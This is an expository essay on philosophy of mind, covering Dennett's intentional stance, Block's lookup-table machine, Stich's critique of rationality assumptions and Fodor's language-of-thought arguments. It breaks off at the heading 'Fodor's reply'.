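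Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects chemical C in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. This one rule covers all its feeding, so we don't need beliefs about food to explain it. But suppose another animal gets food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. All that unites these cases is that the animal can do something to get food and makes movements that tend to get it. We cannot describe this pattern without mentioning food, and Bennett thought this entitles us to say that the animal wants food and thinks that what it is doing will get it some. To allow for mistakes, he added that a situation need only be similar enough, given the animal's senses, to ones in which it could get food.

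The condition also helps settle what an animal believes and wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to think that a leopard is nearby, or just to climb a tree. To show that it wants them to think a leopard is nearby, we would need a range of cases in which the call always tends to make them do something that would make sense if a leopard were nearby, but does not always make them climb a tree.

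An ordinary thermostat fails the test, because everything it does falls under the rule that its switch closes when the temperature drops below the setting. The design stance captures what thermostats with different mechanisms share just as well as talk of what they want, because it treats them all as devices for closing a switch below a set temperature. The improved thermostat does much better, because ordering fuel and checking the weather stripping are very different activities, connected by the fact that they help to keep the room warm. Bennett accepted that unity is a matter of degree, but he pointed out that a thing can have none at all.

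Bennett suspected that Dennett already half accepted the condition. In 1988 Dennett had written that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation of an animal's behaviour "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account". If he had explicitly adopted the condition, he could no longer have said that a thermostat has beliefs, but very little else in his view would have changed. Dennett (1993) replied to Bennett in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, but chose to concentrate on evolution instead.

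Fodor also faced a slippery slope objection. Critics asked how he could tell which things have the inner representations his theory requires, and why he should deny them to paper clips. He answered in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), which *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989) summarises and criticises. Fodor called a property "nomic" if it figures in laws of nature. Light intensity is nomic, so a single-celled organism like a paramecium could respond to it through a simple lawful connection. Fodor argued that only a creature with mental representations can respond selectively to a non-nomic property, such as being a crumpled shirt, which figures in no law of nature.

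An ordinary thermostat fails this test too, because temperature is clearly a nomic property. The improved thermostat seems to pass once it can recognize huddled, shivering people by sight. Fodor and Bennett started from very different views of belief, but both drew the line at roughly the same place, in the middle of Dennett's series.

Fodor's way of drawing the line is doubtful. The thermostat's eye presumably works by detecting edges and movements, which do figure in laws. We could then explain each of its responses by some complicated combination of these, without mentioning shivering. To reject that explanation, we would already have to know that the device represents people as shivering, which is what we were using the test to find out. *Representational Capacity* offers counterexamples and judges Fodor's arguments provocative but inconclusive.

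### A machine that looks up every answer

A thermostat is a poor candidate for belief because it does so little. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can behave as capably as we like and still seems to have no mind. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to anything said in a conversation.

Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, and a large and clever team lists all of those in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.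 It continues this way, giving sensible replies for the full hour, but Block thought that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation.

Block argued that the trick would work for behaviour in general. An intelligent creature could have eyes that send its brain only pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many sequences of such pictures of a given length, so programmers could in principle list them too, along with a sensible response to each. A robot could then act like a person in every situation by looking up what to do. We could use the intentional stance to predict this robot as well as we predict each other, so on Dennett's definition the robot seems to have as many beliefs as we do.

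Ruth and Sally do not help Dennett here, because Block agreed that very different inner processes can produce intelligence. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent merely because they process information differently from us. He claimed only that some kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies, are not enough for intelligence.

One obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block started from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words and arbitrarily supposed that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred such sentences could then go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that if the view is about what intelligence is, a merely possible counterexample refutes it. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, raises a different objection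 to Block's argument, that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

Dennett's reason in *True Believers* for expecting something like a language of thought is relevant to the size of Block's machine, though the paper does not mention Block. When engineers add ten per cent to what a system must handle, its inner complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, and a brain has limited room. Dennett concluded that his test for belief, though it looks shallow, severely limits what can be inside anything that passes it.

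Block considered a similar move by artificial intelligence researchers, who might define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without running into this explosion. He replied that this would concede his point, because it would make intelligence depend partly on inner processes. Dennett can avoid that concession by leaving inner processes out of his definition and claiming that only certain kinds can in fact produce the right behaviour. But he then has to accept that Block's robot would have beliefs if it existed.

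He had been unwilling to accept this about the Martians' puppets, whose beliefs he could attribute to the Martians. But Block's programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never hear it, so the beliefs the machine seems to express about the judge's last remark cannot be the programmers' beliefs.

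## Must anything that has beliefs be rational?

Block's robot is a reason to think that Dennett counts too many things as believers, but other critics thought he might count too few. Taking the intentional stance means treating a believer as a rational agent. People forget things, contradict themselves and make arithmetic mistakes, so if only rational agents have beliefs, it is unclear whether people have any.

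### Why the intentional stance assumes rationality

In an example of Dennett's, a man stands under a tree in the rain. We would normally say that he wants to stay dry. But he would also stand there if he wanted to get wet, believed that stepping out would get him wet, and irrationally stayed where he was. If we set no limit on how irrational people can be, we can ascribe almost any beliefs to anyone.

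Quine had already faced this problem in translation. He thought that if a linguist's translations have the speakers of an unfamiliar language constantly agreeing to obvious contradictions, we should blame the translations. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis extended it from translating people's words to working out what they believe.

Dennett argued in *Intentional Systems* that we can predict nothing from someone's beliefs unless we assume that she also believes what follows from them. Suppose a chess player believes that her queen is under attack and that only one move will save it. If we can't assume that she will put these beliefs together, we can't rule out her doing "something utterly stupid", so knowing her beliefs doesn't help us predict her move.

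No one could meet a strict standard of rationality. As Stich pointed out, an ideally rational agent would have no contradictory beliefs and would believe every logical consequence of its beliefs. If it accepted the axioms of geometry, it would already believe every theorem that follows from them.

Dennett's rule that a system has the beliefs it ought to have also leaves the meaning of "ought" unclear. He didn't mean a moral duty, and he left the details to his planned intentional system theory. Stich doubted that such a theory was possible. Ought Nixon to have believed that he would not be impeached? When a frog sees a fly, ought it to believe that an insect is nearby, that food is nearby, or only that flicking out its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth? Stich thought that we have no idea how to answer most questions like these. Where we have intuitions, some come from logic and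 others from ideas about what evolution would favour, and the two sources often conflict.

Suppose an animal falls ill after eating a berry and from then on avoids everything that looks similar. It has jumped to a conclusion, and most of the foods it now believes to be poisonous are harmless. But if other food is plentiful, this habit may help it survive. So natural selection can favour false beliefs and bad reasoning, which weakens Dennett's suggestion that we can expect evolved creatures to be rational. He could avoid the problem by defining rational thinking as whatever thinking natural selection favours. But then we would have to study an animal's body, surroundings and history before we could say what it believes, and the intentional stance was meant to let us predict behaviour without knowing such things.

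### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich imagined buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich thought we would assume that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head. Dennett had written that when someone does not do what we predicted, we first look for something he did not know or a goal we had overlooked, and question his rationality only after that. On this view, we would first have to wonder whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat his customer. Stich replied that nobody would think of these explanations first.

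In everyday terms, the boy knows what a quarter is worth and what the lemonade costs, and wrongly believes he has given the right change. An ideally rational agent could not make this mistake, because the correct change follows from what the boy knows. Dennett had written in *Brainstorms* that there is "no coherent intentional description" of a person whose beliefs contradict each other. Stich thought this was true only of ideal agents, since we have no trouble describing the beliefs of a man who has miscalculated the balance in his checking account.

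We often need to describe people as less than ideally rational when we decide whom to blame. Stich gave the example of an astronaut who sends his spacecraft into a spin by setting the controls wrongly. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand. Or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window, knew that its gravity was affecting the craft, and forgot to allow for it. These are different failings, and neither makes sense if we treat the astronaut as ideally rational. Nor do some desires make sense if we treat people that way. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still want the bar at the checkout and buy it.

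Psychologists also need to describe mistakes in reasoning, which they could not do if people had only the beliefs of an ideal reasoner. In a famous experiment, Peter Wason showed people four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people chose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. By the 1980s there were many such results, and Stich wrote in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that much of what psychologists had found would appal Aristotle, who thought of man as the rational animal.

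The obvious solution is to lower the standard of rationality. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad*, a critical reading of Dennett's programme, quotes his advice to start from perfect rationality and revise "downward as circumstances dictate". We could imagine agents with various limits on memory and reasoning, and use whichever best predicts a particular person's behaviour. Dennett considered this idea in the 1970s but could see no principled way to choose the standard. An ideal agent would make every valid inference from its beliefs, a real one makes fewer, and something that made none would have no beliefs at all. He compared picking a point between these extremes to adding a rule that a chess game is still legal with up to a certain number of illegal moves. In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" he was more willing to admit that we learn from experience how people tend to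 think, though he still held that this knowledge rests on a framework of what they ought to think.

Dennett therefore faces a dilemma. If his standard of rationality is ideal, people constantly fail to meet it. If he lowers it until they pass, calling people rational only means that they reason as people do, and we have to observe them to find out how that is. The second problem is less serious, because even a low standard excludes anything that never draws a conclusion from what it believes. Stich himself thought the lower standard clearly preferable to the ideal one, but he complained that Dennett would still be describing people as imperfect versions of an ideal that nobody had managed to specify.

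### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich proposed to do without the ideal and rely on the likeness account he had applied to Jacques and Boris. On this account, the boy believes he gave the right change if his state is similar enough to the one that would lead us to say so ourselves. Two states are similar in this way only if they lead to similar inferences. We can't find words for the beliefs of someone whose reasoning is very different from ours, which is why we struggle to say what a severely deluded person believes. But we sometimes get our sums wrong too, so we can easily say what the boy believes.

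Stich supported this with two examples about responsibility. Otto, a factory worker, has to memorise the rule that if the red light flashes he must order everyone to leave. One day it flashes and he does nothing. He says he was paying attention, saw the light and remembered the rule, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would not accept this excuse, and would suspect that he was asleep or had some sinister motive. Oscar is a safety engineer who fails to prevent an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger. But nobody knew that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later, so we excuse him.

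Neither man drew a conclusion that followed from what he knew, so both fell short of ideal rationality. We treat them differently because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. This is good evidence that we understand other people's mistakes by comparing them with our own. The comparison does not explain why people make those mistakes, but Stich was only trying to describe how we ascribe beliefs to one another. Unlike Dennett, he also thought that these ascriptions commit us to inner states that cause behaviour, so psychologists could discover that there are no beliefs. In his 1983 book he used the likeness account to argue against a science of belief.

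Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, objected to accounts of this kind. A three-year-old hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, roughly the distinction between sentences that are true by their meaning alone and sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. The child realises that his father has beliefs about this distinction that the child doesn't understand and couldn't express, and he is surely right. But on the likeness account, for the child to be right, his father would have to be in a state that would normally lead the child to talk about the distinction, and no state would do that. Fodor and Lepore thought it absurd that what one person can believe should depend on what someone else can say.

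Stich can reply that the father's belief is an inner state, which exists whether or not the child has words for it. The likeness account would then explain only how we say *what* someone believes. This limit is reasonable, but Stich then needs another explanation of what the child means when he thinks that his father has some belief or other.

### Dennett's reply in "Making Sense of Ourselves"

Dennett (1981) replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. He argued that when someone makes a mistake, it becomes unclear what the person believes, and that we have to move from the intentional stance to the design stance to explain the mistake.

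The boy may have subtracted wrongly and carefully counted out the wrong amount, or subtracted correctly and then miscounted the coins. Or he may have got distracted and handed over some coins without any settled opinion about how much they were worth. In that case, there may be no fact about which false belief he had. His mind failed to carry out a procedure correctly, much as a faulty calculator might.

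This account is plausible for a single slip but less convincing when someone makes the same mistake regularly. If the boy gives two cents too little every time someone buys a lemonade with a quarter, we can ask him to write out the sum and see exactly where he goes wrong. The more regular his mistake, the easier it is to say what he believes. Similarly, people who turn over the 4 in Wason's experiment can tell us they think it will help test the rule. So Dennett's reply works worst for the systematic errors that psychologists study.

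Dennett had already discussed how we predict mistakes. In a footnote in *Brainstorms*, he imagined someone predicting that a chess player will forget about a knight once his opponent moves her queen. He admitted that we make such predictions in terms of what people believe and forget, but he thought they rest on loose generalisations about human weakness. If scientists ever established those generalisations rigorously, he thought, they would restate them from the design or physical stance. Dennett is surely right that we need to know how people process the problem to explain why so many of them turn over the 4. But it doesn't follow that psychologists would have to stop mentioning beliefs when they describe that process.

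### Can we predict people without assuming they are rational?

Dennett used the rationality assumption to support interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Fodor and Lepore understood him to argue that we can predict people from their beliefs and desires only if we treat them as fully rational, and that because nobody is fully rational, in ascribing beliefs we interpret people in the light of an ideal and don't simply report facts about them. Fodor and Lepore rejected the premise that prediction requires us to assume rationality.

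They gave the example of a chess player who always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. We can predict that he will fall for the next one without knowing what is wrong with his planning. We can also predict that the Moon will look larger to our friends when it is near the horizon, although psychologists disagree about why it does. We expect the newsboy to bring tomorrow's paper because he reliably does what he intends to do, and we can expect this without working out whether it is rational for him. In each case, we rely on a regular connection between a person's mental states, or between his mental states and his behaviour. If psychology contains laws of this kind, we can use them to predict what people will think and do whether or not those people are rational.

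Even where we rely on people to reason well, they need not reason perfectly. Suppose, to use Fodor and Lepore's invented figure, that people who believe both that *p* and that if *p* then *q* come to believe that *q* 87 per cent of the time. We could still make useful predictions, and the assumption behind them would be true of real people.

Fodor and Lepore also considered the idea that beliefs are mostly true by definition, so that a creature whose supposed beliefs were mostly false would have no beliefs. They replied that it might instead have "shmeliefs", which are just like beliefs except that their definition doesn't guarantee that most of them are true. To rule out shmeliefs, Dennett would need to show that no state can have content unless it belongs to a mostly true and rational system, and he could not show that just by defining the word "belief".

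Some of Fodor and Lepore's examples are stronger than others. Dennett could treat the Moon illusion as a fact about how our visual system works. The chess player is a harder case for Dennett, because the mistake is in the player's reasoning. But when we predict that the player will fall for a fork, we also assume that he wants to win and will respond to the threats he notices. Fodor and Lepore anticipated the reply that such predictions work only against a background of rationality, and complained that nobody had argued for this claim.

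One might argue that we need this background to work out what the player believes. If he loses a rook to a fork, we say that he overlooked the fork rather than that he wanted to give the rook away, because the rest of his play makes sense as an attempt to win. We can't apply a law about people who overlook forks to him until we know that he is one of them. Fodor and Lepore can reply that our evidence that someone has a belief need not be what makes it true that he has it. This seems right, but they then need another account of how a state gets its content, such as the causal one that Fodor favoured.

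Even if they are right about prediction, a law that this player falls for forks does not explain why he falls for them. "Heaven knows why", they wrote. To find out, we would have to study how he plans his moves, which is what Dennett meant by taking the design stance.

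## Why did Fodor hold that beliefs are sentences in a language of thought?

Fodor and Lepore thought that we predict people by relying on regular connections between their mental states. If there are such connections, something in the brain must produce them, and Fodor thought it was sentences in an inner language that the brain uses for thinking. On his theory, to believe there is milk at the store is to have a sentence with that meaning in your head.

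In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor first defined the realism that this theory was meant to support. A realist about the attitudes accepts that some mental states have content, have causes and effects, and roughly obey the generalisations of folk psychology. For example, someone who wants milk and believes she can get it at the store will tend to go there unless something stops her.

The last condition matters because a brain state could have content and effects without being anything like a belief. In an essay in Dennett's *Brainstorms*, scientists find brain activity that carries detailed information about the tension of the eye muscles and helps control vision. People don't ordinarily have beliefs about the tension of their eye muscles. In his review of *Psychosemantics*, Dennett complained that Fodor sometimes forgot this condition. Fodor summed up his view as a commitment to states with content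 and causal powers, and left it unclear what to call someone who accepts such states but thinks they are too unlike beliefs to vindicate folk psychology.

Fodor's opening argument for realism was that folk psychology works extremely well and we have nothing to replace it with. Dennett replied that the doubters, from Quine on, had never denied this. He wanted an argument from this to the existence of inner states with definite contents, but found only Fodor's suggestion that "maybe we had better try to hold on to them". Dennett is right that practical indispensability does not show that such states exist. Navigators rely on calculating as if the stars were fixed to a turning sphere, even though no such sphere exists.

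Dennett still thought Fodor's suggestion was a good research strategy. Geneticists made progress by treating Mendel's genes as real units, written in DNA like expressions in a language. This was an oversimplification, and there may be no genes in the classical sense, but biologists could hardly have discovered the molecular details without it. In the same way, psychologists could start with realism and retreat to instrumentalism later if they had to. This is a reason to investigate inner sentences, but Fodor's case for believing in them relied on arguments about how thinking works.

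### Three claims of increasing strength

The representational theory of mind is the weakest of Fodor's three claims. On this theory, John believes there is milk at the store because he stands in the right relation to something in his head that means there is milk at the store. Dennett discusses a simple model by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which the brain keeps representations of what a person believes in one place and of what he desires in another. Where the brain keeps a representation and how the brain uses it determine whether the attitude is a belief or a desire, and what it represents determines the attitude's content.

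The computational theory of mind adds that thinking is a causal process in which one representation leads to another because of their form, much as a computer manipulates symbols without using their meanings. Someone could accept that the mind has inner representations but reject this account of thinking. David Hume, for instance, believed that the mind contains ideas but tried to explain thinking by the associations between them.

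The strongest claim, the language of thought hypothesis, is that the representations have parts and a grammar. *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* (2020) finds two claims in the appendix to *Psychosemantics*. The first is that attitudes are relations to symbols that have meaning, and the second is that these symbols are structured like sentences. The inner sentence for "John loves Mary" has separate parts that mean John, Mary and loving. The same parts can occur in other inner sentences, and what a sentence means depends on its parts and how they are arranged.

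Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that defenders of the hypothesis literally mean that people have sentences in their heads. They do not expect a surgeon to find anything that looks like writing. Dennett pointed out that inner words could differ by location in the brain rather than by shape, and that electrical potential could determine their order. But two inner sentences that differ in grammar must also differ physically, or the brain could not respond to the grammatical difference. Fodor did not claim that all representations are sentences, and in 1975 he also defended mental images.

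### How a mechanism can keep in step with meaning

Brains are physical, and physical processes don't respond to meanings as such. So it is puzzling that people's thoughts so often follow from one another. Fodor's solution is easiest to see in a very small machine. Suppose its store of beliefs contains two strings of symbols:

1. J → M
2. J

The machine follows one rule. When it finds a string with an arrow, it checks whether the symbols to the left of the arrow also occur in the store as a string on their own. If they do, it adds a copy of whatever is to the right of the arrow. Here it finds J on the left of the arrow in line 1 and J alone in line 2, so it adds a third line:

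3. M

Now suppose that J means that John ran, M means that Mary swam, and the arrow means "if … then". The machine has gone from "if John ran, then Mary swam" and "John ran" to "Mary swam". Whenever the first two lines are true, the third must be true, so the machine has reasoned correctly, though it only compared and copied shapes.

It also matters which rule the machine follows. A machine could just as easily go from J → M and M to J, but it would then sometimes conclude that John ran when he had stayed at home and Mary had swum anyway. Only the first rule always leads from truths to truths. Logicians had worked out many such rules, and Alan Turing had shown how a machine could follow them. Fodor proposed that the brain is such a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling the tendency of true thoughts to lead to other true thoughts "the most important fact we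 know about minds". He thought nobody before Turing had a remotely plausible idea of how a mechanism could be rational.

This explains how a machine can make the right inferences once its symbols have meanings, but not why J is about John. Fodor needed his causal theory of content to explain that.

The explanation also covers only part of thinking. Bogdan accepted it for inferences like the machine's but thought they were the exception. When he listens to a conversation, he acts on what is new to him and relevant to his plans. If he had already known it, the same words with the same meaning would not have moved him to act. A defender of the computational theory could reply that this, too, depends on how the new sentence interacts with those already stored. But then the brain needs a way to find the relevant sentences among everything the person knows.

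Fodor doubted that there could be a science of how people make up their minds. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that anything we know might turn out to be relevant when we decide what to believe. Scientists succeed by isolating small systems and studying them separately, and he thought that this kind of thinking could not be isolated. Dennett pointed out that Fodor held this doubt while championing cognitive science.

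### "The only straw floating"

In *The Language of Thought*, Fodor argued that inner representations are part of the best psychology we have. Psychologists explained perception, learning and choice as information processing, and had no serious alternative. These explanations make no sense unless something in the head carries the information. Dennett's review of the book, reprinted in *Brainstorms* as "A Cure for the Common Code?", calls this kind of psychology "the only straw floating", a phrase borrowed from Jerome Lettvin. Dennett thought Fodor was largely right about this, but did not think it was enough to support the claim that there is a whole language of thought.

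One of Fodor's examples was deliberate choice. On the theories he had in mind, an agent lists the actions open to her, works out the likely consequences of each, ranks them and chooses accordingly. She therefore needs a way to represent actions she has not yet performed. Fodor added that these actions can be arbitrarily complicated, so she needs a system that can produce an unlimited number of representations.

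Dennett doubted this was true of moles, chickens or fish. Such animals mostly have to choose between fighting, fleeing, feeding and mating. Even with a dozen variations on each, an animal would need only about fifty representations, and it could have a separate one for each option, with no grammar. He also asked why we should think a fish computes how deep to swim. A diving bell settles at the right depth through smaller and smaller corrections, presumably without computing anything.

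Dennett's more general objection was that a theory can predict what an animal will choose without describing how it chooses. Suppose hamsters always make the choices that Bayesian decision theory recommends, given their evidence. Dennett thought Fodor's argument implied that their brains must then contain formulas of probability theory, which he did not believe. The objection holds, because very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. To show that hamsters calculate, we would need evidence about how they choose as well as what they choose.

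Fodor had some evidence of that kind about people. People find it easier to follow an instruction to take all the spades out of a pack of cards than one to leave in all the cards that are not spades. The two instructions describe the same task, so a theory that mentions only what people believe and want cannot easily explain why one is easier. We can explain it if people represent the task in different forms, one of which contains a "not". Dennett accepted that such results show something in us works rather like a representation. But insects can also learn to tell one class of things from another, and it seems far-fetched that they do so by putting hypotheses into words.

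Fodor also thought that children learn the word "chair" by forming and testing hypotheses about which things it applies to. They have to frame these hypotheses in some language, and it cannot be the one they are still learning. He drew the surprising conclusion that the inner language must be innate and already rich enough to express anything a child could learn to say, including "airplane".

Dennett replied that a child need never arrive at a definition. She might reject the ideas that all chairs are red, that they are all in the living room and that they all have cushions, and accept that a chair has to be able to hold Daddy's weight. These judgments together might let her use the word correctly, without any inner sentence stating what a chair is. This reply counters Fodor's claim that the child must end up with an explicit rule. It is weaker against his claim that the inner language is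 innate, because Dennett's child is still testing hypotheses and needs something to frame them in.

### The arguments of 1987

In "Why There Still Has to Be a Language of Thought", the appendix to *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor gave three arguments that inner representations must have the structure of sentences. His opponents could accept that there are inner representations but still deny that they have this structure.

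Fodor began with the principle that if a cause produces a combination of effects, it probably contains the causes that produce each effect separately. For example, if one intention makes you raise your left hand, another makes you hop on your right foot, and a third makes you do both, it is reasonable to suppose that the third contains the other two. Fodor acknowledged that this is only a presumption. An electrician can wire one switch to a light, another to a fan and a third to both, and the third switch does not contain the others. But nobody would install a separate switch for every combination of a thousand devices. The principle is convincing only when there are very many combinations, and then it is much the same as Fodor's argument from the number of thoughts we can have.

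Fodor also argued that mental processes need structured objects to work on. The rule in our small machine applies to J → M only because that string has a part on each side of the arrow. If the machine represented "if John ran, then Mary swam" by a single symbol with no parts, the rule would have nothing to match or copy. In psychologists' theories of how we understand speech, the listener likewise has to represent the sounds, words and grammar of what she hears. This is a good argument for anyone who already accepts that thinking is computation of this kind, but it has no force against someone who thinks that hamsters can choose well without calculating.

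Fodor's best-known argument appeals to two features of human thought. The first is that human thought is productive, meaning there is no upper limit to the number of thoughts we can have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of thinking that the dog is on the deck. We can also think that the dog, which chased the squirrel, is on the deck, and then that the dog, which chased the squirrel, which foraged for nuts, is on the deck. A finite brain could manage this if it had a limited stock of inner words and rules for combining them. But nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, and a critic can deny that we could, so Fodor put more weight on the second feature, which does not depend on infinity.

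Thought is also systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It might instead have been like the ability of a tourist who has memorised a phrase book, who may be able to ask where the station is but not where the hospital is. People who speak a language are not limited in this way, because they understand sentences by understanding their parts. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* reconstructs the rest of the argument. To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses, so if our understanding of sentences is systematic, our thinking must be too. We explain why our understanding is systematic by the structure of sentences, so we should explain why our thinking is systematic by the structure of thoughts.

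One could reply that systematicity requires thoughts to have parts that can be rearranged, but not that those parts form sentences. A map with a pin for John and a pin for Mary can show John to the north of Mary or Mary to the north of John. But it is hard to see how a map could show that *if* John ran, then Mary swam, or that John did *not* run. So the argument from systematicity is strongest when combined with the one about mental processes, because logical inference suggests that at least some thoughts are put together like sentences.

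Dennett replied differently, writing that all three arguments could be recast to suit an instrumentalist, though he did not recast them in his review. On systematicity, an instrumentalist might argue that we would not interpret someone as thinking that John loves Mary unless she could tell the lover from the loved, and that anyone who can do that can also think that Mary loves John. Systematicity would then follow from what we require before we ascribe such thoughts. Some philosophers do deny that a mind could be unsystematic. Even so, the brain must be organised in a way that lets a person meet this requirement, and Fodor proposed how. The instrumentalist's argument removes the need for inner sentences in the definition of belief, but it does not explain how the brain meets the requirement.

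### Who reads the sentences?

Ordinary sentences mean something only to people who can read them. If the brain contains sentences, it seems that someone inside must read them. That reader would need sentences in his own head, and a smaller reader to read those. In "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett presented this regress as an old problem. Hume did not want an inner self to look at his ideas, so he had to make the ideas "think for themselves", which he failed to do.

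Dennett thought that computers had shown how to solve the regress. When a program issues a command to dig, the command operates the shovel through a series of switches, without anyone having to read and obey it. He compared this with the old puzzle about whether a sperm cell contained a tiny man, or a description of one that something would then have to read. DNA turned out to be a code that cells copy and use without anyone reading it. So Dennett, who had once pressed a version of the regress against Fodor, agreed that it does not refute the language of thought. But he thought that, in this solution, a message's role in the system determines its meaning, which Fodor could not accept as an account of content.

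A related regress is more serious. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if those premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts it but still refuses, so Achilles needs yet another premise, and so on forever. Our small machine would be in the same position if its rule were just another stored string, since it would need a second rule for applying the first. The machine therefore has to be built to draw some conclusions without consulting a further rule.

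A thinker therefore cannot store everything it knows as sentences. Fodor had written that organisms differ from things like falling stones in that they represent the rules they follow, and that these representations help to cause their behaviour. This can't be true of every rule, though it may be true of some, and the language of thought hypothesis requires only inner sentences and some built-in ways of using them.

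### Tom's brother in Cleveland

If beliefs are sentences in the brain, a skilled enough surgeon should be able to write one in. In "Brain Writing and Mind Reading", another essay in *Brainstorms*, Dennett imagined a surgeon who tries to give a man called Tom the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend later asks Tom whether he has any siblings, Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name.

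Tom might be startled and realise that he has no brother, or he might insist both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thought that the surgeon would not have given Tom a new belief in either case. To do that, the surgeon would have to add many other beliefs that fit with it, such as a name for the brother and memories of growing up with him. Dennett also suggested that Tom might unconsciously make up these other beliefs himself, and had heard that there was some experimental evidence for this.

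Dennett said that the story does not show that brain writing is impossible, and Fodor has a good reply to it. On his weak version of functionalism, a sentence in the brain is a belief only if it is connected in the right way to perception, behaviour and other mental states. Tom's sentence does little except make him say something odd, so Fodor could say that the surgeon has given Tom a sentence with the right content but has not made it work as a belief.

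They would still disagree about what the sentence means. For Dennett, nothing in Tom could mean that he has an older brother unless it fitted in with much else that he believes. Fodor thought that content does not depend on a thinker's other beliefs. In *Psychosemantics* he refused to rule out a creature whose whole mental life consisted of the thought that three is a prime number. The story of Tom can't settle this, because it shows only that a belief needs other beliefs to have its usual effects, and both men could agree about that.

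### Zebras in overcoats

Fodor claimed that to have an attitude, such as a belief, is to stand in a computational relation to an inner sentence. Dennett objected with the example that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. You have probably believed this for years, although you had probably never thought about it until now. Nobody is born with this belief, and it is not plausible that we all worked it out in childhood, even unconsciously. So we seem to believe it without having the inner sentence.

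There is no end to such beliefs. You also believe that New York is not on the Moon, that salt is not sugar and that tweed coats are not made of salt. The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and perhaps a million to be very intelligent. Dennett thought these figures were far too low if we count everything a person believes, and that no brain has room to store a separate sentence for each belief.

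The obvious solution is for the brain to store a limited number of sentences and derive the rest when needed. But then saying that you believed this about zebras last week means that you *would* have produced the sentence if asked. That describes a disposition, and Fodor had ridiculed philosophers who analysed attitudes as dispositions. He joked that if you paid him enough, he would stand on his head if and only if you said "chair", but that this would have nothing to do with his knowing what "chair" means.

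The objection succeeds against the claim that every belief is an inner sentence. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor defended the narrower claim that there must be an inner sentence whenever an attitude takes part in a train of thought. You may have had no sentence about zebras and overcoats last week, but you had one when you read about them and agreed. This version also fits the arguments for the language of thought better, since they concern how one thought leads to another, not how many beliefs a person holds without thinking about them.

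Dennett had already gone some way towards accepting this view. In "Brain Writing and Mind Reading", he argued that brain writing was much more plausible for judgments, the particular thoughts that occur to us at particular times, than for beliefs. We have indefinitely many beliefs at once but make judgments one at a time, so a finite brain with a grammar could easily represent judgments. Judgments are also as definite as sentences. If it occurs to you that our mothers bore us, you know whether you are thinking about birth or boredom.

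But Dennett did not think that finding people's judgments would always tell us what they believe. He imagined an art critic called Sam who buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may really think they are good, or he may be deceiving himself out of love. Even if scientists could read Sam's dying judgment that his son was a great artist, that judgment might be part of the self-deception. Dennett suspected that there might be no fact about whether Sam really believed the paintings were good.

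Fodor's narrower claim also commits him to a stricter requirement. If an attitude really guides what a system does from moment to moment, the system must have an inner sentence with that content. Dennett thought he knew of a counterexample, a chess program that kept bringing its queen out too early.

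## Does a chess program want to get its queen out early?

Dennett heard about this program from the designer of a rival one, who complained, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Bringing the queen out in the first few moves is usually a mistake, because the opponent can attack it with less valuable pieces and gain time while it retreats. The designer could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. So the remark ascribed a belief to the program and helped to predict its play. But according to Dennett, the program contained nothing that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", although it represented plenty of other things explicitly. The early queen moves emerged from computations about those other things.

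If the designer's remark was literally true, the program had a belief without a matching inner sentence. This would refute Fodor's claim in *Psychosemantics*, quoted in Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), that every attitude involves a relation to a mental representation. It would not show that there are no inner representations, since the program has many. But if most of the beliefs we use to explain people's behaviour were like this one, folk psychology could be as successful as Fodor said and still tell us very little about what people's brains represent.

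### Fodor's reply

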